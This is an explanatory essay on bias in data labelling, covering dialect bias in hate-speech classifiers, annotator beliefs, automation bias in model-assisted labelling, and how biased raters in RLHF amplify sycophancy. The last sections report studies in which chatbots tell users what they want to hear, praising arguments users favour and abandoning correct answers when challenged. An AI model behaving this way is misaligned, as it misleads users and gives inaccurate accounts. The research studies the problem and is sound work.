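African American English is a group of dialects spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. It includes words that are insulting from an outsider but friendly between speakers, so an annotator who does not know the dialects may mistake a greeting for abuse. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) use Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, to illustrate the problem. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", a neutral remark in African American English, and a score below 10% to "I saw him yesterday".

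Sap and colleagues examined two datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

They then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that the first dataset's annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English (vocabulary associated with white users). In the second dataset, the corresponding figures for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

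The first classifier's accuracy did not reveal this, because it was higher on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Together with the false-positive rate, the 94.3% figure implies that annotators had labelled at least 87% of the African American English test tweets offensive. A classifier could therefore score well on those tweets by marking nearly all of them offensive.

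How the dataset's creators collected tweets may partly explain that high share. They began with 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech, and such lists can include words that Black speakers use among themselves. Tweets in African American English may have entered the dataset largely because they contained words that annotators would take for insults.

The classifiers showed the same pattern on new tweets. In a separate collection, the first classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The gap was narrower when Sap and colleagues compared users by self-reported race: 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users.

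It is harder to say how much of this is error. Sap and colleagues' claim that the labels are skewed assumes that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. The false-positive rates depend less on that assumption, because they count only tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive. But a classifier will tend to flag too many posts from any group whose posts are often labelled offensive, even when those labels are right.

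Their second experiment tested whether annotators would label tweets differently when prompted to consider the author's dialect or race. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated a sample of 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw each tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was told to consider the author's likely race directly. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

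| What annotators were told | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of whether it offended the annotators themselves. Annotators may have realised that they had misread the dialect and corrected themselves. Some may also have given milder ratings to avoid looking prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues recognise, since three quarters of the annotators were white. The experiment had no independent standard for which tweets were harmless, so it can't show whether the more lenient annotators had become better at telling a hostile tweet from a friendly one.

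### What annotators believe

Annotators' knowledge of a dialect is distinct from their beliefs about its speakers. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compared annotators' ratings with their answers to questionnaires. In the larger of its two studies, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five that expressed prejudice against Black people, five in African American English and five that merely contained swearwords. One questionnaire measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial that racial inequality exists or resentment of racial minorities.

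Annotators who scored higher on this scale rated the prejudiced posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.574). They rated the posts in African American English as only slightly more racist (0.089) and no more offensive. Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation in the first set of racism ratings and less than 1% in the second. The paper's abstract reports the two findings side by side, which makes them look more similar in strength than they are.

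Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English, although the researchers had expected a difference. The researchers had chosen posts in the dialect without vulgar words, which excluded the reclaimed slurs that annotators are most likely to misread. In the second study, where 173 people rated 571 more varied posts, politically conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. The difference was larger for posts that contained a reclaimed slur.

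To see whether such beliefs reach a deployed system, the researchers compared Perspective's scores for the prejudiced posts with annotators' ratings of how racist they were. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored above average on the racist-beliefs scale and 0.17 for those who scored below average. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers describe this part of their work as a pilot.

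Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) measured stereotypes more directly in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*. They asked 857 American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims, women and liberals, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The participants then decided which of 56 social-media posts about these groups were hate speech. They labelled posts about a group as hate speech about 3% more often for each extra point of intelligence they gave it on an eight-point scale, or roughly 23% more often over the whole scale. Ratings of warmth, which combined friendliness, helpfulness and lack of violence, had no significant effect.

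This finding is the closest of these to group attribution bias, because it links an annotator's belief about a typical member of a group to labels on particular posts. It suggests that people are less likely to recognise an attack on a group they consider less capable. However, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues chose posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and the effect may be smaller on clearer ones. They also measured beliefs that participants already had, so something else about them could explain both their beliefs and their labels.

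### Members and non-members of the targeted group

Other researchers compare annotators by who they are. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used about 136,000 labels that more than 8,000 people had given to nearly 40,000 posts. They compared annotators who had a given characteristic with those who did not, on the same posts. They measured how often the two sides disagreed (prevalence) and how one-sided the disagreements were (intensity):

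intensity = (harsher labels − milder labels) / (harsher labels + milder labels)

If the two sides disagree on 20 of 100 labels, and the group in question gives the harsher label in 15 of those 20, prevalence is 20% and intensity is (15 − 5)/20 = 0.5.

Giorgi and colleagues tested whether people are more sensitive to hate against their own group. Members and non-members differed significantly for 16 of the 29 characteristics examined, with members harsher in ten cases and more lenient in six. The intensity of these differences was mostly 0.25 or less in either direction. The largest exceptions involved transgender annotators and targets, where disagreement was frequent and one-sided. Across all combinations of annotator and target, 46% showed a significant difference, but most of these were also mild. Age had a more regular effect. Teenagers and young adults generally applied the hate label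 less readily than others, and older annotators applied it more readily.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) designed the dataset *ModelCitizens* to compare toxicity ratings from members of a group with those from non-members. It has 6,822 posts and about 40,000 ratings from 828 annotators in the United States. The posts concern eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three members of the group and three non-members rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

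Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Non-members gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people. They also called posts about Jewish people toxic more often. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the disagreements were more evenly balanced. The direction of disagreement therefore depends on the group being discussed. If a company corrected all non-members' labels for oversensitivity, it would make the labels on posts about Asian people worse by members' standards.

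The posts are somewhat artificial. Suvarna and colleagues took 2,520 statements from an earlier collection of machine-written text, and the other 4,302 posts place those statements in short conversations that a language model wrote. Context can help annotators understand a post, but it also gives them more to disagree about. The added conversation reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups.

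### What a difference between groups can prove

Some of that 27.5% would have appeared even if group membership made no difference. Suppose two panels of three annotators come from the same population and decide by majority, and each annotator has a 30% chance of calling a particular post toxic. Each panel will call it toxic with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, so the panels will disagree 2 × 0.216 × 0.784 ≈ 34% of the time. If each annotator's chance is 10%, the panels will disagree about 5% of the time. Agreement among annotators in *ModelCitizens* was fairly low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the group discussed), so ordinary differences between individuals could explain a good part of the 27.5%. The better evidence for a group difference is that disagreements about some groups leaned consistently one way, and that members' and non-members' ratings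 differed significantly.

A real difference can still have several causes. Suppose the football post, "you people never learn", is a reply to a Muslim fan. A Muslim annotator may know from other references in the thread that it is a joke about the team. Another may have received threats that began this way. A non-Muslim annotator may understand the joke but think that a site should not host it. Group attribution bias requires treating a belief about a group as evidence about this writer or this post. None of these annotators has done that, but an annotator who assumes the writer is hostile because "fans of that club are all racists" has.

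The studies of annotators' identities cannot separate these causes, because identity is correlated with knowledge, experience and values. The dialect experiment suggests that missing knowledge is a cause, though a wish to appear unprejudiced could also explain its results. The questionnaire results suggest that beliefs and values play a role, and the lack of a difference between Black and white annotators on African American English is a reason not to use race as a proxy for them.

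The party-name experiment has the best design for this purpose. Researchers could show annotators the same post with the target's group changed at random. If the labels changed with the group, the wording could not be the reason. The result would still not be conclusive for toxicity, since the same words may actually do more harm to one group than to another. The design would work best with a question that has the same answer whichever group appears, such as whether the writer makes a threat.

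Whether a difference counts as an error also depends on what the researchers asked. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets. Members of that group have better information about this, so it is reasonable to treat their answers as the standard, although they often disagree with each other. *Annotators with Attitudes* asked people for their own opinions, and an annotator cannot easily be mistaken about what offends them. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct labels to compare with, so by "overestimating" hate they mean only giving harsher labels than other people did.

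### Disagreement as error or as information

There are practical reasons to reduce several annotators' answers to one label. A moderator must either remove a post or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Calculating an error rate also requires deciding which answers are correct. On this view, disagreement mostly means that the guidelines are vague or the annotators careless, and the remedy is a stricter definition.

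Rahman and colleagues divided the judgement of whether a tweet is hateful into smaller steps. Annotators marked any derogatory or violent language, identified the group it targeted and then decided whether the tweet was hateful. The final decision matched the earlier steps for 94.5% of tweets, so annotators mostly applied the definition as intended. They still disagreed with each other, with raw agreement of 72% and a kappa of only 0.16. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, though, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.58. Stricter definitions can make each annotator more consistent without making different annotators agree. They also don't guarantee fair labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* points out that some datasets with detailed definitions still show the bias against African American English.

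The opposing view is that a single label hides whose judgement it represents. Voting keeps any error that most annotators share, and minorities are easy to outvote. In the larger study in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 13% of annotators were Black. If a company drew panels of five at random from such a pool, about half would have no Black member (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and fewer than 2% would have a Black majority. The researchers therefore recommend training models to predict different annotators' responses instead of one averaged answer.

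*ModelCitizens* provides a small test of how much the choice of labels matters. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model on three versions of the labels and scored each against members' judgements:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy against members' labels |
|---|---|
| Non-members only | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Members only | 75.2% |

The members' labels had an advantage because members also supplied the test answers, but they beat the combined labels by only 0.3 points, or about two of the 669 test posts. A combined label may therefore lose little when members make up half of the panel, as here. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary panels, which may include no members.

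The harder objection to keeping annotators' disagreement is that some of it comes from prejudice. Annotators who denied racial inequality also tended to see less racism in posts that attacked Black people. A model that preserves every annotator's view will preserve theirs, even though it is not a sound basis for moderation. Supporters of keeping disagreement therefore still have to decide which views should count, which is much of the problem they hoped to avoid.

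A single label is easiest to justify when the question has an answer that someone could look up or establish, such as what a word means in a dialect. For these questions, a company should ask people who know, even if they are outnumbered. How much offence a site should tolerate is a policy decision that the company has to make, because more annotators or better statistics will not produce a correct answer. In both cases, it helps to store the individual ratings, along with relevant information about the annotators. The company can then calculate a single label whenever it needs one without losing the ratings.

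## Checking labels that a model has suggested

Once the discussion site has a working model, the company can use it to suggest a label for each new post. In this process, called pre-annotation, an annotator approves or changes the suggestion, and the company stores the result as a human label. Annotators can undercorrect by accepting a wrong suggestion or overcorrect by changing a right one.

Companies use pre-annotation mainly to save time and money. *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) timed eight experienced annotators as they marked what restaurant reviews praised or criticised and in which words. They took 24.2 seconds per review with a language model's suggestions and 34.8 seconds without, a saving of 30.5%. The study did not test whether the labels were as good. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that non-experts who check a model's labels can also take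 over much of the work of scarce specialists, even in a highly specialised task.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot for the finding that errors are more systematic in pre-annotated data and more random when people label unaided. The study looked at part-of-speech tagging, which means marking words as nouns, verbs and so on. Majority voting tends to keep the errors that annotators share, so showing several annotators the same wrong suggestion can do more damage than the number of errors implies.

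### Why people accept wrong suggestions

Survey organisations had a similar problem. Their clerks turn written answers, such as a description of someone's job, into standard codes, and a second clerk may then check the first one's code with that code in view. Beck and colleagues draw on research into this practice, known as dependent verification, for four reasons why a checker may let a mistake through:

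- People try to save effort, and accepting a suggestion usually takes less work than correcting it.
- They rely on rules of thumb, such as judging a system by its first few answers.
- They may accept an answer because they like or trust its source.
- They expect a system to be logical, so they assume that even an odd suggestion has a reason behind it.

People who want to save effort would most naturally accept a suggested label without checking it, which is weak automation bias. People who trust the model or its logic could also check the label and still defer to the model.

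Beck and colleagues tested the first three reasons on 2,784 crowdworkers. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and decided whether the statement was correct. Companies report emissions in three "scopes": their own direct emissions, those from the electricity they buy, and other indirect ones. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves rather than using an AI, so they knew which were wrong and how.

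The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a 75p bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

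Participants who had to supply the correct value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. The effect was small, and they handled 68% of suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the others. After adjusting for participants' characteristics and the time they took, Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy. They write in their abstract that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept errors, but they don't mention there that it also stopped people from changing some right answers.

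One table may explain part of this. The suggested figure for BlackBerry was right, but participants could only recognise this if they knew that there are two ways to account for purchased electricity. Only 21% handled the table correctly, so anything that discouraged people from making corrections would have improved their accuracy on that table.

The first three suggestions had no clear effect on how participants treated the rest. This counts against the idea that people quickly settle on an opinion of a system, but the test was fairly weak because wrong suggestions can lower people's trust only if they notice them, and many participants probably missed at least one of the three. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or participants may already have been trying their best.

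Participants caught 82% of digit errors, where the suggested number was misspelt or invented, and about 77% of errors where the number came from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. The 18% of digit errors they missed are the best evidence of automation bias here, because the suggestion did not match the table on the screen. The missed rule errors are harder to interpret. The rules were also on the screen, but someone who misunderstood them might have made the same mistake without any suggestion. The experiment had no group who worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused.

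### Attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues surveyed attitudes to AI and automation a week before inviting people to the task, and had answers for 1,230 of the participants. Those with more favourable attitudes left more errors uncorrected and were less accurate, while more sceptical participants rejected more correct suggestions. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, though, so another trait that goes with scepticism could explain the result.

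Sceptics also had an advantage in the experiment, because four of the seven suggestions it measured were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting all seven would have scored 43%. Suppose a sceptical annotator accepts 25% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones, while a trusting annotator accepts 40% and rejects 10%. With the experiment's mix, the sceptic is right 77% of the time and the trusting annotator 73%. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, the sceptic is right about 80% of the time and the trusting annotator 87%. The sceptic still accepts fewer of the model's errors, but rejects twice as many of its correct suggestions. A company that chose annotators for their scepticism would therefore need to know how often its model was wrong.

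The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. Beck and colleagues think the first group more closely resembles the people a company would ordinarily recruit. They also warn that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they check their own systems.

### Labels that depend on interpretation

Many labels depend on how an annotator interprets a text, unlike an emissions table, which has a correct answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2024) in which analysts listed the topics in a set of texts. Analysts who saw a language model's topics produced different lists from those who did not.

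Schroeder and colleagues studied the same problem with a fixed set of labels, using 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. Their main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 themes, such as family and friends influencing a health decision. Five crowdworkers labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as a list of "suggested tags", as a list attributed to AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

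The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggestions the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

If the suggestions did not put annotators off any labels they would have chosen anyway, panels that saw them accepted roughly 70 to 80% of the suggested labels that an unaided panel would have left out. Individual annotators may have changed their minds less often than that. For example, if seeing a suggestion raises each annotator's chance of choosing a label from 30% to 60%, the chance that at least three of five choose it rises from 16% to 68%.

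The range of 81–87% covers all three ways of showing the suggestions, so attributing them to AI made little difference. This suggests that anchoring accounts for much of the effect, although people who saw only "suggested tags" may have guessed that a machine produced them. The label "AI" mattered a great deal in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, but there the alternative was being told that the answers came from another person.

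The suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain the extra time. Hellwig and colleagues' annotators probably saved more time because they had to mark exact phrases, so a good suggestion spared them a lot of clicking. Reading a quote and deciding what it means takes about as long with a suggested label as without one.

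Annotators who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better than those who saw none, but they failed as many of the questions that checked their understanding. These questions were easy, and nearly everyone had agreed on the answers in a trial, so they could not have revealed a subtler misunderstanding.

### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

Researchers often score a labelling model with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found:

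F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 20 quotes have a theme in the ground truth and the model assigns that theme to 25 quotes, with 10 in common. Precision is 10/25 = 0.40, recall is 10/20 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.44. Now suppose the annotators see the model's suggestions and add eight of its other 15 choices to the ground truth. The model's answers haven't changed, but 18 of them now match the ground truth, which has grown to 28 quotes. Precision rises to 18/25 = 0.72, recall to 18/28 = 0.64, and F1 to 0.68.

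Schroeder and colleagues found an even larger increase. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when they scored it against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. When they repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for the theme of health education and support from community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of a post-pandemic future, where it had already agreed well with the unaided annotators.

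Neither 0.47 nor 0.79 has to be GPT-4's true score. Unaided annotators make mistakes too, and these can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose the discussion site's model is right about 95% of posts. Unaided annotators are each wrong on a random 20%. When they see the model's suggestions, they accept 70% of the wrong ones and reject 5% of the right ones. With majority votes of five, and no other links between people's errors, the results are:

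| | Unaided labels | Labels made with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels after voting | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Model's measured accuracy (true figure 95%) | 89.8% | 99.1% |

The suggestions improve the labels but make them a worse test of the model. About 97% of the remaining label errors come from the model, and the test counts those as correct answers. A competing model that was right on 98% of posts, and made its errors independently, would score only 93.9% against the same labels, so the company would keep the worse model.

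Real models may share some errors, so a rival would not always lose this much. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an average F1 of 0.62, higher than either model's score against the unaided annotators. Labels made with one model's suggestions may therefore also favour similar models.

Schroeder and colleagues recognise that no careful researcher would knowingly score a model on labels it had influenced. It can still easily happen by accident. A team may ask people to review a model's output, record what they approve as human labels, and set some of these aside for testing months later. A fair test needs labels from people who did not see the model's suggestions, even if the team uses pre-annotation for its training data.

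Assisted labels can also change the findings of a study that counts them. One theme in the New York codebook was "basing decisions on data", a reason for deciding whether to be vaccinated. Unaided annotators gave this label to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the three personal motives for health decisions. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text gave it to 19, the same number as for the wish to get back to normal. A health department might conclude from the first set of labels that evidence hardly influenced people's decisions, and from the second that it was a common motive.

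GPT-4 had given the label to only 12 quotes, according to an appendix to the paper. If so, at least seven of the 19 cannot be copies of its suggestions. Annotators who saw the label suggested on some quotes may have started to look for it, or to define it more broadly, on others. The figure of 12 may not be exact, however, because GPT-4's reported F1 for this theme is 0.81, and counts of 12 and 19 allow at most 0.77.

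### Whether agreeing with the model is a mistake

The increase from 4 to 19 would be a loss of accuracy only if the unaided annotators were right. The codebook defines the theme broadly, as any mention of considering data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. Its example is a speaker who decided against the vaccine after seeing studies about heart problems. Annotators who relied on the theme's short name may have missed remarks like this, and GPT-4's suggestions may have brought them closer to what the community workers meant. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model's suggestions, but without an independent standard it can't show whether they became more or less accurate.

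*WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives examples of people missing labels that a model found. Annotators labelled more than 10,000 short texts in several languages according to what each revealed about the speaker. An expert later relabelled the texts on which the annotators and the model had disagreed. On these texts, the annotators' precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often only about 0.5, so they had rarely chosen a label wrongly but had missed many. For instance, annotators overlooked an Italian remark that something did not look vegetarian, which the model labelled correctly.

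The recall of 0.5 exaggerates how often annotators miss things in general, because the expert looked only at cases of disagreement. But the pattern is plausible for any task with many possible labels, since an annotator has to think of each one before choosing it. A model's suggestions can remind annotators of labels they would have missed. They can also cause annotators to miss more labels, if annotators treat the model's list as complete and stop looking for what it left out, which would be an omission error.

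People also sometimes improve on the model's labels. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 participants checked boxes that a model had drawn around objects in images. The researchers measured how well each box matched a carefully redrawn one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The model's boxes scored 86.9% on average. After review, the average was 88.3%, or 89.0% if the interface showed where the model was uncertain. Review without this information therefore removed only about a tenth of the model's error.

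A company can ask someone who has not seen the model's suggestion to decide where a box should go or whether a figure is in a table. For these labels, following the model is a mistake when the model is wrong and an improvement when it corrects a person's error. Mistakes and improvements are harder to tell apart when the labels are themes. GPT-4's F1 of 0.20 for health education and support suggests that its interpretation of that theme may have differed from the unaided annotators'. Schroeder and colleagues point out that annotators who follow such suggestions may end up measuring the model's interpretation of the theme.

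### Expert annotators

Schroeder and colleagues expected that specialists, or people who knew the community, might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. Most evidence about experts is reassuring, but little of it tests that expectation directly. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes a study by Gray and colleagues in which legal experts labelled sentences from court opinions faster with a language model's suggestions, and did not rely on them completely. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which reports an earlier project to remove personal details from 2,100 pathology reports, also found that pre-annotation saved time and made little difference to quality, but warned that a poor tool could lower quality.

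*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison. A language model drafted the main facts in 893 pathology reports, such as the type of cancer and how far it had spread. Two pathologists corrected the draft, and a third settled their disagreements. The two also labelled 196 of the reports without the draft. Kappa, the measure of agreement, was the same with and without the draft in 72 of 93 combinations of annotator, organ and type of fact, and the average change was only 0.015. Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

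This is evidence against a large effect, though weaker evidence than they suggest. Kappa would not reveal a wrong entry that both pathologists had accepted. The two pathologists also labelled the same 196 reports with and without the draft, so their memory of a case could have made the two sets of labels more alike. Chow and colleagues then scored their model at 92.0% accuracy against the labels the pathologists had made from its draft. If the draft did influence the pathologists, that score is too high.

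*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) also relies on agreement between annotators, who labelled hate speech with hints from a model and then labelled 500 new examples without them. Kappa was 0.59 with the hints and 0.57 without, which the paper treats as evidence that the hints had a negligible influence. If the hints had strongly influenced the annotators, they would probably have raised agreement more, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. However, agreement cannot show how often annotators accepted a wrong hint.

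The number of changes experts make is not a good measure either. *ROBoto2* (2025) presents a tool that helps reviewers judge how far flaws in a clinical trial could distort its results. Reviewers can change anything the model has written. These changes can be counted, but the paper acknowledges that it is not known whether the model influenced the answers reviewers left alone. An expert may keep an entry because it is right, because they did not check it, or because it made a doubtful reading seem reasonable.

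The effect of expertise is also hard to separate from the effect of the task. Chow and colleagues' pathologists were looking for facts that a report often states outright, while Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers were interpreting conversation. Crowdworkers might also resist suggestions when looking for stated facts, and experts might follow them when interpreting conversation. A better test would plant known errors in the suggestions, as Beck and colleagues did, and compare the mistakes of experts who saw them with those of experts who had no suggestions. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which describes a system for labelling signs of diabetic eye disease, calls for research on how often clinicians confirm a wrong label. The greatest concern it raises here is about microaneurysms, tiny bulges in retinal blood vessels that are hard to see even without a misleading suggestion.

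## Ratings of chatbot answers and the reward models trained on them

A chatbot's answer to an open question has no single correct label, so developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Suppose the discussion site adds a chatbot, and a user tells it that the moderators deleted a harmless post out of spite. Answer A explains which rule the post broke. Answer B sympathises and says the moderators overreacted. A rater who has also had posts deleted may choose B, and the company then trains the chatbot on that choice.

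The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text (pretraining). They then train it on examples of good answers (instruction data).
2. The model writes pairs of answers, and raters choose the better one in each pair.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that those the raters chose get higher scores than those they rejected.
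4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from the model that came out of the first step.

In the last step, people never see most of the answers, so any bias the reward model has learned from raters affects far more answers than the raters judged. Companies often combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says ChatGPT's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

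### The Bradley–Terry model with a biased rater

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. A one-point difference gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a two-point difference gives it 88%. In training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. The total penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often raters prefer each answer.

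Now suppose raters care about quality, *q*, but also favour some other feature, *f*, such as agreement with their own view. If β is the strength of this bias, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*q*_A − *q*_B + β(*f*_A − *f*_B))

Suppose the accurate answer, A, is better than B by 0.5, but B gains 0.8 from agreeing with the rater. Unbiased raters would choose A 62% of the time, while these raters choose it σ(0.5 − 0.8) = σ(−0.3), or 43%, of the time. The reward model can reproduce that figure only by scoring B 0.3 points above A. It has learned *q* + β*f*, and it can't separate quality from bias using the comparisons. As with voting, adding more raters who share the bias doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate of −0.3 more precise.

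The last step can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*kr*) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here *r* is the answer's reward and *k* is the strength of training. If the chatbot chooses between A and B, and gave the agreeing answer 30% of the time before this step, the results are:

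| Strength of training (*k*) | Agreeing answer, biased raters | Agreeing answer, unbiased raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 21% |
| 5 | 66% | 3% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.3% |

A smaller bias can do harm without reversing the raters' preference. If agreement were worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, raters would choose A 52% of the time and training would reduce agreement. But at *k* = 5 the chatbot would still agree 21% of the time, compared with 3% if the raters had no bias. A company that measured the chatbot before and after training would see an improvement and might never notice that the bias had made it smaller.

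The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives the agreeing answer. If it did so only 1% of the time, biased training at *k* = 5 would raise this to about 4%, rather than 66%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little to amplify when a model already gives the right answer with high confidence, whatever the user believes.

They also show that knowing which answers raters usually prefer is not enough to predict the effect of training. Suppose a chatbot has ten equally likely ways to agree with a mistaken user. Raters prefer each of nine to an answer correcting the user 60% of the time, but reject the tenth 99% of the time because it is absurd. On average, the agreeing answers score slightly lower than the correction (by about 0.09), so very weak training makes agreement less common. Stronger training removes the absurd answer and favours the other nine, which makes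 agreement more common.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong. In the first example, a penalty of 0.3 would be just enough to keep agreement at 30%. A penalty of the full 0.8 would reduce it to the level unbiased raters would produce. Applying either penalty requires reliably detecting agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief.

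To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistake or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that gave in scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user on those questions where giving in had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest.

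This supports their account of amplification, but it is weaker evidence about raters. A reward model may also score a wrong answer highly because it lacks the information to identify the right one.

### Evidence that raters favour agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When challenged, they often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

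Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

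No single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24 in the Bradley–Terry formula, far less than the 0.8 in the example. If the worse of two answers had a bonus of 0.24, raters would still choose the better one about 56% of the time when it was better by 0.5. The true effect may be larger, because GPT-4's labels were imperfect and the statistical method pulls estimates towards zero. But a bias of this size would mainly affect choices between answers that raters see as similar in quality.

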